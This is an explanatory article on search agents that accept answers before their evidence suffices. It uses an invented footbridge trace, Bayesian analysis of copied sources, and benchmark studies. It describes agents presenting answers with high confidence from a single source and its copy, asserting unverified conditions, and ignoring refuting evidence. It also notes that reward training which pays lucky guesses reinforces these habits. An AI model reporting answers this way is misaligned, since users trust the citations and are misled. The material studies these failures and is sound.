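# Premature answer acceptance by search agents: is one confirmatory search enough to verify a claim?

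## What does a search agent do when it checks an answer?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly choosing whether to search, read a page or give its answer. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links for a person to read, whereas a search agent writes the queries, opens some of the links and returns an answer, usually with citations. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial products such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Perplexity among the leading examples.

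Search agents often check an answer before giving it, but the check is often short. After finding a plausible answer, the agent runs one more search, reads another page that agrees, and stops. Whether the extra search verifies the answer depends on where the second page got its information and how the agent found it. *Premature answer acceptance* is giving an answer before the evidence meets a stated standard of sufficiency.

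### The loop

Most current search agents descend from a method that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced for question answering over Wikipedia. The model writes some brief reasoning, issues an action, receives text, and reasons again. In the original version, it had three actions: "search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" gave the answer and ended the run. The agent in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) has more tools, including Google Scholar and a Python interpreter, but uses the same loop.

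Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, write such a run as a sequence of thoughts $\tau$, actions $a$ and observations $o$:

$$H_T = (\tau_0, a_0, o_0, \dots, \tau_t, a_t, o_t, \dots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

The last action, $a_T$, is the answer. Each thought and action depends on the history before it. A check is just another search, which the model may or may not perform, because the sequence has no separate step for checking. Ko and colleagues point out that such a run does not guarantee that the agent has verified every condition in the question.

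A search agent also sees less than the full web page. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a search returns up to three results per query, as titles, addresses and snippets. If the agent opens a page, a separate language model reads it and passes on an extract and a summary, written for the agent's current goal and no longer than 2,048 tokens. *GISA* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking assistants, returns ten results and also uses a model to summarise pages for the agent. A summary written to answer "when did it open?" may well omit the footnote that shows where the date came from.

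### An invented example

The following trace is invented. A user asks when the footbridge in a small town opened.

1. The agent searches for the town's name and "footbridge". The results include a local-history page and, lower down, a scanned volume of the town council's minutes.
2. It opens the local-history page, which gives the opening year as 1931 and cites nothing for it.
3. It reasons that 1931 looks right and that it should check, so it searches for "footbridge opened 1931".
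4. The top result is a travel page with the same year. The travel writer copied the date from the local-history page, without credit.
5. The agent answers 1931, with high confidence and two citations.

The council minutes, which the agent never opened, record the opening in 1934.

In principle, this looks like decent practice. The agent had a *candidate answer* (one it was considering but had not yet given) and looked for a second page rather than relying on only one.

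### What ended the search

An agent's *stopping rule* is whatever determines when it stops searching and answers. The rule can be in the code around the model, in the prompt, or in habits the model learned in training. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the full algorithm and prompt for a training method of the same name, which combines all three.

The code enforces a budget. Search-R1's outer program ends the loop after a set number of actions. Yao and colleagues capped ReAct at seven steps on one dataset and five on another because more steps did not improve its results. Developers who use Anthropic's *Web search tool* can set a maximum number of searches, and Anthropic's documentation gives one to three as typical for a single-fact question. When an agent in *Dr.Credit* runs out of turns without a valid report, it can no longer use tools, and the model writes a report from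 whatever it has collected. A budget controls cost but takes no account of what the agent has found.

The prompt tends to leave the model to judge when it has searched enough. Search-R1's prompt instructs the model to answer if it finds "no further external knowledge needed". Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, told their agents to answer "when you are confident". The software company LangChain gives more detailed rules in its developer guide, *Build a multi-step web research agent with subagent delegation*. Its prompt allows two or three searches for a simple question and five for a complex one, discourages searching "for perfection", and lists conditions for stopping at once. One condition is "Your last 2 searches returned similar information". The footbridge agent meets this condition because one of the two pages it found was copied from the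 other.

Models also follow such rules loosely. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that had silently failed and returned irrelevant paragraphs. Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of the questions. Adding "answer after five useless results" to the prompt helped only two of four open-weight models stop based on the evidence, and only partly. The surrounding code had to remove every action except answering before all the models stopped in line with their judgments. The agents in this experiment searched for too long, the reverse of the footbridge case, so it cannot show that agents also stop early against their own judgment. It does show that judging evidence and acting on that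 judgment are separate abilities, and that instructing a model to act on its judgment does not reliably make it do so.

Search-R1's training rewards the model only when its final answer matches the reference answer word for word, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-checked answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) notes that the model has to learn how to search from this reward alone. It found that Search-R1's query recall, a measure of how much relevant material the queries bring back, was 4.5 points lower after training than before. *KARL* (2026), a report on another trained agent, found that training cut the average run from 51.1 steps to 36.3 on practice questions the model could already solve every time. Some of the steps removed were wasted, but the trained agent also gave up early more often. The report suggests that the model may have learned a spurious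 link between short runs and right answers.

None of this amounts to a test of whether the evidence is sufficient. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of research agents among misleading pages, puts the usual arrangement formally:

$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad u_t \in \mathcal{Q} \cup \{\text{stop}\}$$

At each step, the policy $\pi$ (the model together with its prompt) takes the history $H_t$ as input and outputs either a query from the set of possible queries $\mathcal{Q}$ or "stop", so the same model writes the queries and chooses when to stop. In Xi and colleagues' general description of a search agent, the loop runs "until sufficient information is acquired", but they define none of its operations (planning, reflecting, acting, selecting evidence and generating a response) as a test of sufficiency. They also describe some designs in which the agent drafts an answer, grades it and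 searches again if the grade is poor. In the single-agent versions, the same agent writes and grades the answer.

There are exceptions. *Don't Stop Early*, by Choubey, Huang and colleagues, builds evidence-based completion criteria into a research system for businesses. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an external controller that can order one more search when an agent tries to stop, but its trigger depends on the model's confidence in the known correct answer, which is available only in training and testing. In *Harness-Search* (2026), the agent proposes ending the search, and an auditor tries to write the answer from the collected evidence. The auditor then either accepts the proposal or sends the agent back with a note on what is missing. It checks whether the needed information is present, whether the retained evidence supports the answer,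 and whether the evidence is coherent. This is a real test, but the footbridge answer would probably pass it because the year is present, two pages support it and they agree, and none of the criteria concerns where the pages got the year.

### What the two pages established

"The source says so" can mean several things, and the footbridge case pulls them apart.

A page *states* a claim when the claim appears in its text. Both pages state that the bridge opened in 1931. A citation usually shows only that the page states the claim. Anthropic's tool, for example, attaches up to 150 characters of the cited page to each citation so that a reader can see the words. The example in its documentation gives Claude Shannon's birth date after one search, citing one Wikipedia page.

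A page *supports* a claim with evidence when it gives some reason to believe the claim beyond stating it, such as a reference to a record, a photograph of a dated plaque, or an account of how the writer knows. Neither footbridge page does this. A bare statement on a careful site still has some value as testimony, but that value depends on the site's reputation for care, which the agent in the trace never checked.

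A page's evidence root is the original record, observation or report that its support comes from. A second page *independently corroborates* the claim when its evidence root is different from the first page's. The travel page takes its date from the local-history page, so both dates have the same root, which could be a misremembered year or a misread plaque. Counting the two pages as separate evidence is *false corroboration*.

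The claim is *true* if the bridge opened in 1931. Truth doesn't follow from any of the others, since even two independent witnesses can both be mistaken. A page can also be right without giving any evidence. The council minutes could contain a clerk's error too, but they are better evidence because someone close to the event wrote them at the time.

An agent can go from the first of these to the last without detecting the difference, because both appear as a sentence with a year in it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that search, self-critique and memory improve exploration in AI systems that do scientific research, but do not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim.

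### Looking for agreement and looking for trouble

The agent's second query was a *confirmatory search*, a search made after finding a candidate answer to see whether other pages agree with it. A *disconfirming search* looks for evidence that the candidate is wrong. This distinction predates language models. In the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, people learn that the triple 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, and they propose other triples to discover it. Many guess "even numbers going up by two", try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time. The rule is any three increasing numbers, and only a triple that breaks their guess, such as 1-2-3, would reveal the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) extends this work to language models and locates confirmation bias in how a model selects evidence during exploration, rather than in how it interprets evidence it already has.

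The wording of a query affects which pages a search engine returns. A search for "footbridge opened 1931" favours pages that contain "1931", which a page dating the opening to 1934 need not. Xiao and Yu saw something like this in small collections of fictional documents. In one condition, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, documents with the contrary evidence then appeared in the search results 55.5 percentage points less often, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries. Because the search tool ranked documents by matching words, Xiao and Yu could not tell whether Luna favoured the guess or merely repeated it. The footbridge query would return the same results in either case. Three of the other models showed no detectable loss.

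At three points in the trace a different action would have exposed the error:

1. **After reading the local-history page.** The page gave a year and no source. Councils keep records of public works, and the minutes were already in the result list. Opening them would have shown 1934.
2. **When writing the second query.** "Footbridge opening council", with no year in it, would have let pages with other dates compete. A disconfirming search, say for "footbridge construction 1932", could have turned up signs that the bridge did not exist yet.
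3. **After reading the travel page.** A search for its exact sentence would have led back to the local-history page. That alone would not have produced the right year, but the agent would have been left with one source instead of two, and with a reason to go on to the minutes.

Each of these takes about as much work as the search the agent made. Xiao and Yu also told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, with mixed results, so knowing the better action does not yet fix the problem.

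### When acceptance counts as premature

Whether the agent accepted the footbridge answer prematurely depends on how much evidence would have been enough. Suppose the standard is either a record from the time of the opening or two pages that draw their evidence from different original sources. The agent had neither, so by that standard it accepted its answer prematurely.

Suppose the minutes had given 1931 after all. The agent's answer would be correct, but the agent would still have based it on one unsupported date and a copy of it. This would also be premature answer acceptance, because the definition depends on the evidence the agent had when it stopped, not on whether the answer was correct. Grading by final answers alone would count this run as a success, and a reward like Search-R1's would reinforce it.

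Ko and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an answer *underverified*, even if it is correct, when the retrieved evidence refutes or fails to support at least one condition in the question. Their standard concerns whether the evidence covers every condition, while the one above concerns whether the sources are independent. The footbridge question has a single condition, and an evaluator could reasonably mark it as satisfied once a page gives the year. The same answer can therefore meet their standard and fail the one above, so evaluators need to state which one they are using.

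An agent that insists on verifying every condition can run out of steps before it answers. *KARL* describes a question with five conditions on which the untrained model, GLM 4.5 Air, kept trying to verify all five and used up its 200 steps without answering. The trained agent could not verify the last condition either, but it answered anyway, after 57 steps in one attempt and only seven in another. *KARL* treats this as sensible commitment under uncertainty. It surely is when a mistake would matter little, but if an error would be hard to correct later, someone should check the source records first.

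### Where the answer goes next

People use search agents largely to avoid doing the reading themselves, and many will presumably act on a cited answer without opening the sources. Opening them would not help much in the footbridge case, because both links work and both pages give 1931.

The next reader is increasingly another agent. In LangChain's guide, sub-agents do the searching and report to an orchestrator, a coordinating agent that is instructed not to do research itself. The orchestrator merges the sub-agents' citations and gives each distinct web address its own number. In its last step, labelled "Verify", it rereads the user's request and confirms that the report covers every aspect of it with proper citations and structure. At that step, the 1931 date would be a finding with two numbered sources, and the orchestrator would have no instruction to look for a third.

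## How much should a second agreeing page raise confidence?

The footbridge answer has two citations, and most readers would trust it more than an answer with one. How much more they should trust it depends on how likely the second page was to give 1931 even if 1931 were wrong. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, turns this into a number. In odds form it is

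$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### Deriving the ratio

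Suppose an agent reads a page that states a claim, then a second page that states it too. Let $c$ be the chance that the second page copied the first. Let $r$ be the chance that an independent page states the claim if the claim is true, and $q$ the chance that it does if the claim is false.

A copy repeats the claim whether or not it is true. A page that is not a copy states the claim with chance $r$ or $q$. Adding the two routes to agreement gives

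$$P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{true}) = c + (1-c)r, \qquad P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{false}) = c + (1-c)q$$

and the likelihood ratio of the second page is

$$\frac{c + (1-c)r}{c + (1-c)q}$$

Suppose that after reading the local-history page, the agent is 80% sure the footbridge opened in 1931. Suppose also that an independent page would give 1931 with probability 0.8 if that year is correct and 0.05 if it is not. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the value of agreement falls.

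| Chance that the second page is a copy ($c$) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

The fall is steep because $q$ is small. An independent page would rarely give the same wrong year, so nearly all the false agreement comes from copying. The ratio also can't exceed $1/c$, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least $c$. If there is an even chance that the second page is a copy, its agreement can at most double the odds, which raises confidence from 80% to 89%, however careful its author would have been when working alone. With the footbridge numbers, an agent has to be at least 87% sure that the second page is not a copy for its agreement to raise confidence from 80% to 95%.

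Disagreement behaves differently. If the second page does not give 1931, it cannot be a faithful copy, and the factor $(1-c)$ cancels:

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-r)}{(1-c)(1-q)} = \frac{1-r}{1-q} = \frac{0.2}{0.95} \approx 0.21$$

That lowers confidence from 80% to 46%, whatever the value of $c$. A page that might be a copy is weak evidence when it agrees, but the chance of copying does not weaken the evidence when the page fails to agree. This is a reason to look in places where a different year might turn up.

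Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 265) illustrates the bottom row of the table with a person who buys "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that its report is true. He uses the example to make a point about memory. Someone unsure of a train's departure time tries to check it by picturing the timetable, and Wittgenstein objects that the picture confirms nothing unless it can itself be tested for correctness. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent".

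A second copy of the paper rules out a misprint in the first, or a misreading of it. This is somewhat useful to search agents, which often read pages through another model's summary. Seeing 1931 twice makes it less likely that the summariser garbled the date, but it is not evidence about the bridge itself.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation uses the same value of $c$ whether the claim is true or false, but real copying rates may differ. Suppose a wrong date makes a better story, so writers copy it 95% of the time and the right date only 50% of the time. The ratio is then 0.94, and agreement slightly *lowers* confidence. If the travel writer instead checks dates before borrowing them, and copies true ones 60% of the time and false ones 30%, the ratio rises to 2.7 and confidence to 92%, because the checking adds some independent evidence.

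The formula also assumes that copies are faithful, and that nothing other than copying made the second page's writer more likely to make the same mistake as the first. The starting 80% must account for the evidence from the first page but not the second. Finally, the formula assumes that the agent would have read the second page regardless of its content. This last assumption fails in the footbridge trace because the agent put "1931" in its query.

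### What naming the answer does

Suppose that ten independent pages discuss the bridge, none of them copied from any other. With a neutral query, the agent opens one of them, and if 1931 is wrong there is a 5% chance that the page gives it anyway. With the query "footbridge opened 1931", which brings pages containing 1931 to the top, the agent reads an agreeing page if *any* of the ten agrees, and never looks at the others. The chance of that, if 1931 is wrong, is

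$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

So a false date gets confirmed about 40% of the time instead of 5%. If 1931 is right, at least one of the ten pages almost certainly gives it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.40, or 2.5. That raises confidence from 80% to about 91%. If a neutral query had returned the same page, 98.5% would have been justified. The page is identical in both cases, but the neutral query gives a wrong date fewer chances to be confirmed.

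The effect grows with the size of the pool. With fifty independent pages, a search finds support for a false date 92% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.08, no better than the ratio for a page with a 90% chance of being a copy. The web has many more than fifty pages on most subjects, though far fewer on one small bridge.

Most of the loss comes from ignoring the rest of the results. Had the agent read all ten pages and counted, at least four would have to give 1931 before the tally favoured it. A low count is evidence against 1931 even though plenty of pages about a bridge give no date. If only three in ten independent pages would mention the right year, one agreeing page out of ten still counts against 1931, with a likelihood ratio of 0.38, and lowers confidence from 80% to about 61%. An agent that stops at the top result and finds that it agrees should therefore become more confident,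 while an agent that reads all ten and finds only that one agreeing should become less confident.

Copying and selection are separate problems, and they compound. If each of the ten pages also had a 50% chance of having copied the local-history page, at least one would agree with a false date 99.9% of the time. The search would then leave confidence at almost exactly 80%. The footbridge agent was in roughly this position, since both problems affected its search.

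A query that contains the answer is still useful, because finding no agreeing page is strong evidence that something is wrong. The agent has to take that result seriously rather than reword the query until a page agrees.

### The same mistake without copying

Two writers can make the same error without either having seen the other's page. Suppose the bridge has a foundation stone marked 1931, laid three years before the opening, and both writers took the opening date from it. Their pages then share an evidence root, the stone. This affects the formula in the same way as copying, so $c$ should include it.

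Errors that come from different sources are harder to deal with. A contractor's invoice and a newspaper notice might both date from 1931 because work started that year. A writer who relied on the invoice and another who relied on the notice could each mistake the start of construction for the opening. Here $c$ is zero, but $q$ is large. If half of all independent writers would make this mistake, the ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and agreement raises confidence only from 80% to 86%.

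He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a formal test of independence for AI agents with long-term memory. They represent each stored item as a point in a graph, with arrows running from each item to whatever depends on it, and call two items independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised root and the two have no root in common:

$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \quad R_v \neq \emptyset, \quad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset$$

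This test catches the foundation stone, provided the graph records that both pages depend on it. It can miss a shared source behind the original footbridge pages, because neither shows where its date came from. Each would count as its own root, and the two would pass as independent unless the system's policy refused to recognise such pages as roots. The test would also pass the invoice and the notice, which have different roots but the same tendency to mislead. It can also be too strict. A page that cites both the stone and a dated photograph of the opening would count as dependent on a page that cites only the stone, although the photograph adds evidence. Different roots are a good reason to lower $c$, but they don't determine $q$.

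The model that runs the agent can also share errors with a page. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, treat the ideal response to a suggested answer as a Bayesian update, in which a source's agreement counts for less the more often that source makes that particular mistake. In more than ten million trials across twelve models, they found that models accepted wrong answers they were already inclined to give more readily than equally wrong answers from elsewhere. Accuracy also fell faster when outside evidence contained the model's own typical errors than when it contained random errors at the same rate. If a model learned 1931 in training from the local-history page or its copies, part of its initial 80% already comes from that page, so finding it again should add very little.

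### Estimating the chance of copying

An agent rarely knows $c$. Database researchers have worked on the same problem, because companies that merge data from many websites need to know which sites merely repeat others. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al., 2009) gives a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy as examples of errors that spread across many sources.

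Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, describe a method for detecting copying from the data alone. Their basic model gives each independent source an error rate $\varepsilon$ and each question $n$ equally likely wrong answers. The formula above follows from their equations with $r = 1-\varepsilon$ and $q = \varepsilon/n$. The footbridge numbers correspond to an error rate of 20% and four plausible wrong years. The starting 80% is also consistent with this model. If five years are equally likely, the odds of 1931 are 1 to 4, and one independent page with a ratio of 16 raises them to 4 to 1. Dong and colleagues also describe an extension for cases like the foundation stone, where some wrong answers are much more common than others.

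Their method relies on shared *mistakes*. Two careful sources will agree on many true facts, because there is only one truth to agree on. They should seldom make the same error, since there are many ways to be wrong. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for a test on online bookstores, the basic model multiplies the odds that one source depends on the other by

- 1.2 for each true value the two share
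- 400 for each false value they share
- 0.2 for each value on which they differ.

If the initial chance of dependence is 20%, one shared error raises it to 99%, while one shared true claim raises it only to 23%.

Detecting copying this way requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing who copied whom. Dong and colleagues handle this circularity with a program that estimates dependence, counts votes with the likely copies discounted, picks the winning values, and repeats these steps until the answers settle. In one of their examples, three sources agree on a value and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, so the three count as about 2.08 votes instead of 3.

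The bookstore test used an existing data set of 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 shops to try to recover each book's list of authors. For 100 randomly chosen books, checked against the names on their covers, simple majority voting was right 71% of the time. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also weighting shops by their estimated accuracy raised it to 87%. Weighting by accuracy *without* looking for copies gave only 79%. In one set of simulations, this method did worse than simple voting because sources that copy each other's errors also make each other look accurate.

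A search agent checking one date has much less to compare. The two footbridge pages share only one relevant value, and the agent doesn't know whether it is false. It can still look for shared errors in other details. If both pages misspell the engineer's name in the same way, the second almost certainly copies the first or shares a source with it, even if neither credits anyone. Finding no shared error is much weaker evidence that the pages are independent, because a short page has few places for one to appear. Tracing a page's date back to its evidence root would be better where possible.

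### One record against many pages

A historian might ask why an agent should look for a second page at all, since the council minutes would be better evidence for the date than any number of travel pages.

The likelihood ratio can account for both differences in accuracy and copying between sources. In the model of Dong and colleagues, a source with accuracy $A$ contributes a ratio of $nA/(1-A)$, where $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers. With four possible wrong years, a web page that is right 80% of the time contributes 16, and a record that is right 99% of the time contributes 396. Suppose the minutes, which are 99% accurate, give 1934, while two web pages, each 80% accurate, give 1931. If there is a 90% chance that the second page copied the first, it multiplies the first page's ratio by only 1.08, so the two pages together contribute about 17 in favour of 1931. The combined evidence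 still favours 1934 by about 23 to 1.

If the two pages were independent, they would contribute 16 × 16 = 256, and the odds would favor the minutes by only 1.5 to 1. A third independent page would shift the odds to about 10 to 1 in favor of 1931. So a primary record can outweigh many secondary pages, but usually because those pages are not independent of each other. Several independent sources can outweigh one good record, and perhaps should, since minutes sometimes record what a council planned rather than what happened.

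The objection does defeat any rule that demands two pages. One contemporary record can be enough, and an agent that already has the minutes gains little by adding a travel page. But a source should get extra weight only for its closeness to the event or its measured accuracy, because popularity is a poor substitute. When Dong and colleagues counted votes from only the ten bookstores that other stores seemed to copy most, they got the right authors for 58% of the books, which was worse than voting among all the stores.

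Sources can also exploit weighting by accuracy. Dong and colleagues simulated a group of sources trying to plant one false value among 25 others. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed when the others in the group copied their leader's entries exactly. But four succeeded when the leader was right about everything else and the copiers filled in about a fifth of their other entries at random, which made them look more independent.

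### When repeated reports beat independent ones

The philosophical objection is more surprising, because it denies that independence always helps. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, study a scientist who tests a claim with instruments that may not work. Each instrument is either perfectly reliable, with chance $\rho$, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with chance $a$ whatever the truth. The scientist has one positive report and gets another. Is it better for the second to come from the same instrument or from a new one? In their model the new instrument is better only if

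$$1 - 2(1-a)(1-\rho) > 0$$

If each instrument has a 20% chance of working ($\rho = 0.2$) and a broken one reads positive 20% of the time ($a = 0.2$), one positive report raises confidence in the result under test from 50% to 69%. A second positive raises it to about 84% if it comes from an independent instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the *same* instrument. A broken instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that this one works. With $\rho = 0.6$, the usual advice to prefer independent instruments holds again, since two independent instruments give 98.6% and a single one gives 97.5%.

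This result is correct, but it does not apply to the travel page. The second report from Bovens and Hartmann's instrument is a new measurement, which could have come out negative. The travel page copied its date from the local-history page, so the two would agree even if the date were wrong. Their agreement therefore gives no reason to think that the local historian is reliable.

Philosophers who replied to Bovens and Hartmann criticized the same assumption in the model itself. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, build this into Bovens and Hartmann's networks. Their unreliable source is biased toward one answer, and once it has given a false positive it will give another. With the numbers above, a second report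 from the same source then leaves confidence at 69%. They prove that, with such sources, reports from two sources whose reliability is independent always confirm a claim more than two reports that depend on the reliability of one source. A website with a wrong date is much more like a biased source than a random one, since it shows every visitor the same date.

Claveau and Grenier also compare two reports on the same consequence of a hypothesis with two reports on different consequences, and the more varied pair does not always support the hypothesis more strongly. One reason is that a single fact can sometimes nearly settle a question. If a dated photograph of the opening ceremony would do so, having a second expert authenticate it may be worth more than finding another, weaker clue. They conclude that variety of evidence is at best a rule of thumb. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models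 of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. For an agent, the practical question is whether the second report could have come out differently if the first was wrong.

### When to stop

One more page may not be enough, so the agent needs a rule for continuing. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the classic one for cases where observations arrive one at a time. The test in Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, multiplies the likelihood ratios as they come in and compares the running product with two limits. Above the upper limit, the investigator accepts the claim. Below the lower limit, the investigator rejects it, and between the two the search goes on. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the limits are

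$$\frac{1-0.05}{0.05} = 19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.05}{1-0.05} = \frac{1}{19}$$

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof covers a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, which is simpler than most questions people put to a search agent. Still, unlike ordinary stopping rules for agents, the test bases the decision to stop on the strength of the evidence rather than the number of searches, and it counts pages that fail to agree.

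Suppose the footbridge agent starts the product at 1 after reading the local-history page, and every further page agrees. If the pages are independent, the agent needs two more to reach the limit of 19, because one page multiplies the product by only 16. If each page has a 50% chance of being a copy, the agent needs six. At a 90% chance it needs 37, and if every page is a copy it never reaches the limit.

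The error guarantee holds only if the ratios are right. Suppose the agent treats every page as independent, and so scores each agreement as 16, when each page has a 90% chance of having copied the first. If 1931 is false, each new page still states it about 90% of the time. Wald's test would then lead the agent to accept the false date about 99% of the time, though the agent assumes an error rate of 5%. Someone who plants false pages can cause the same failure. The instruction in LangChain's prompt to stop once the last two searches returned similar information has this weakness too, and it lacks Wald's lower limit for rejecting a claim that other pages fail to support.

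## How often do agents answer before the evidence is sufficient?

Researchers who read whole traces of search agents must decide how much evidence is enough, as users of Wald's test must, and the rates they report depend heavily on that decision. Ko and colleagues check whether the retrieved text supports every condition in the question. By that standard, Tongyi DeepResearch gave underverified answers to 52% of their questions. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, check whether the agent's searches returned at least one document from which the right answer follows. On their questions, only about 6% of the answers Tongyi DeepResearch gave were wrong and had no such document among the search results.

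### The Epistemic Ledger

Ko and colleagues call their method the Epistemic Ledger. It is a running table that a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, fills in as it reads a trace. This evaluator first splits the question into conditions. For each candidate answer $k$ and condition $C_i$, it then keeps two entries:

$$E(k, C_i) \in \{\text{satisfied}, \text{refuted}, \text{unknown}\}$$

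$$B(k, C_i) \in \{\text{affirm}, \text{deny}, \text{unaddressed}\}$$

$E$ records what the retrieved text shows, and $B$ records what the agent's written reasoning assumes. An answer is underverified if at least one condition has an $E$ value other than "satisfied" when the agent stops. Four patterns lead to underverified answers, and one run can contain several of them.

| Pattern | Evidence for the condition | What the agent does |
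|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Affirms the condition anyway |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Affirms the condition or ignores it |
| Stagnation | Unknown | Keeps searching, with no change in evidence or belief over the last three steps |
| Premature exit | Unknown | Stops without ever addressing the condition |

Ko and colleagues illustrate all four failures with a search for a singer who must meet four conditions. The first search supports condition 1 for Drake, Justin Bieber and The Weeknd, and the agent settles on Drake. It asserts that Drake meets condition 2 without having retrieved any relevant evidence (bare assertion). A later search returns evidence that Drake fails condition 3, but the agent ignores it (overlooked refutation). The agent then runs repetitive searches that add nothing (stagnation) and answers "Drake" without having considered condition 4 (premature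 exit). The other two singers remain in the ledger as unexamined alternatives.

One of their real traces is closer to the footbridge case. The question asks which rabbi worked for both Congregation Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Congregation Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. The agent learned that Stephen Fuchs had been senior rabbi at Beth Israel, then repeatedly searched for his name together with "Keneseth Israel". One result mentioned a wedding Fuchs officiated and, after an ellipsis, the name of the Philadelphia congregation. The agent answered "Fuchs", but the right answer is Abraham Feldman, who served in Philadelphia from 1920 to 1925 and then moved to West Hartford. In a second run, the agent could see a live version of the ledger and found Feldman with a query that named both congregations and no rabbi.

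### Half of the best agent's answers

The test set has 215 questions from five benchmarks, and each question has at least three conditions that an agent can check separately. Almost half the questions come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. Ko and colleagues ran six trained agents and two prompt-based designs, ReAct and Search-o1. They ran each prompt-based design with a smaller and a larger gpt-oss model. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded shares in the paper.

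| Agent | Right answers | Underverified answers | Right when verified | Right when underverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 7.0% | 94.9% | 40% | 5% |
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% | 71% | 9% |
| HybridDeepSearcher | 16.3% | 86.5% | 69% | 8% |
| DR-Tulu | 17.2% | 90.2% | 70% | 11% |
| Search-o1, 20b | 24.2% | 76.3% | 57% | 14% |
| Search-o1, 120b | 34.4% | 65.6% | 62% | 20% |
| ReAct, 20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 76% | 13% |
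| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% | 75% | 21% |
| ReAct, 120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 71% | 29% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 79% | 37% |

Better agents generally leave fewer conditions unsupported, but even the best one left conditions unsupported on half the questions. About a third of its correct answers were also underverified. Using a larger model does not always reduce underverification. Moving ReAct from the 20b to the 120b model raised accuracy by 3 points, but it also raised the share of underverified answers by 13.5 points.

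Tongyi DeepResearch exited prematurely on 33% of questions, compared with 55% for the smaller ReAct agent and 60% for the larger one. However, it made bare assertions on 20% of questions, compared with 7% for the smaller ReAct agent. Ko and colleagues suggest that training on long searches teaches an agent to address more of the conditions without teaching it to wait for evidence on each. Among the trained agents they compared, the stronger ones also overlooked refutations more often.

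On hard questions, an agent may search for a long time and still answer with a gap in the evidence that it either never noticed or could not close. Tongyi DeepResearch took 48 turns on average and stagnated on 40% of questions. Liu and Zhu found that wrong runs were about two to three times as long as right ones. Haste is mostly not the problem here. The footbridge agent, which stopped after two searches, is more typical of easy questions.

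### SeekBench and the evidence state

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, studied simpler questions. Their benchmark, SeekBench, draws on seven standard question sets, three with questions that need a single fact and four with questions that need several linked facts. A model evaluator, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled 28,493 traces. After each search, it gives the results one point if they are clear ($C_t$) and one if they are sufficient ($Q_t$). The sum is the evidence state:

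$$E_t = C_t + Q_t$$

A state of 0 is poor evidence, 1 is partial and 2 is good. Shao and colleagues use it to measure three competences:

- *Groundedness* is the share of an agent's reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved text supports.
- *Recovery* is how soon a run reaches good evidence or a correct answer after poor results.
- *Calibration*, in their usage, is whether the agent answers when it has good evidence and only then. (The word more often means the match between stated confidence and accuracy.)

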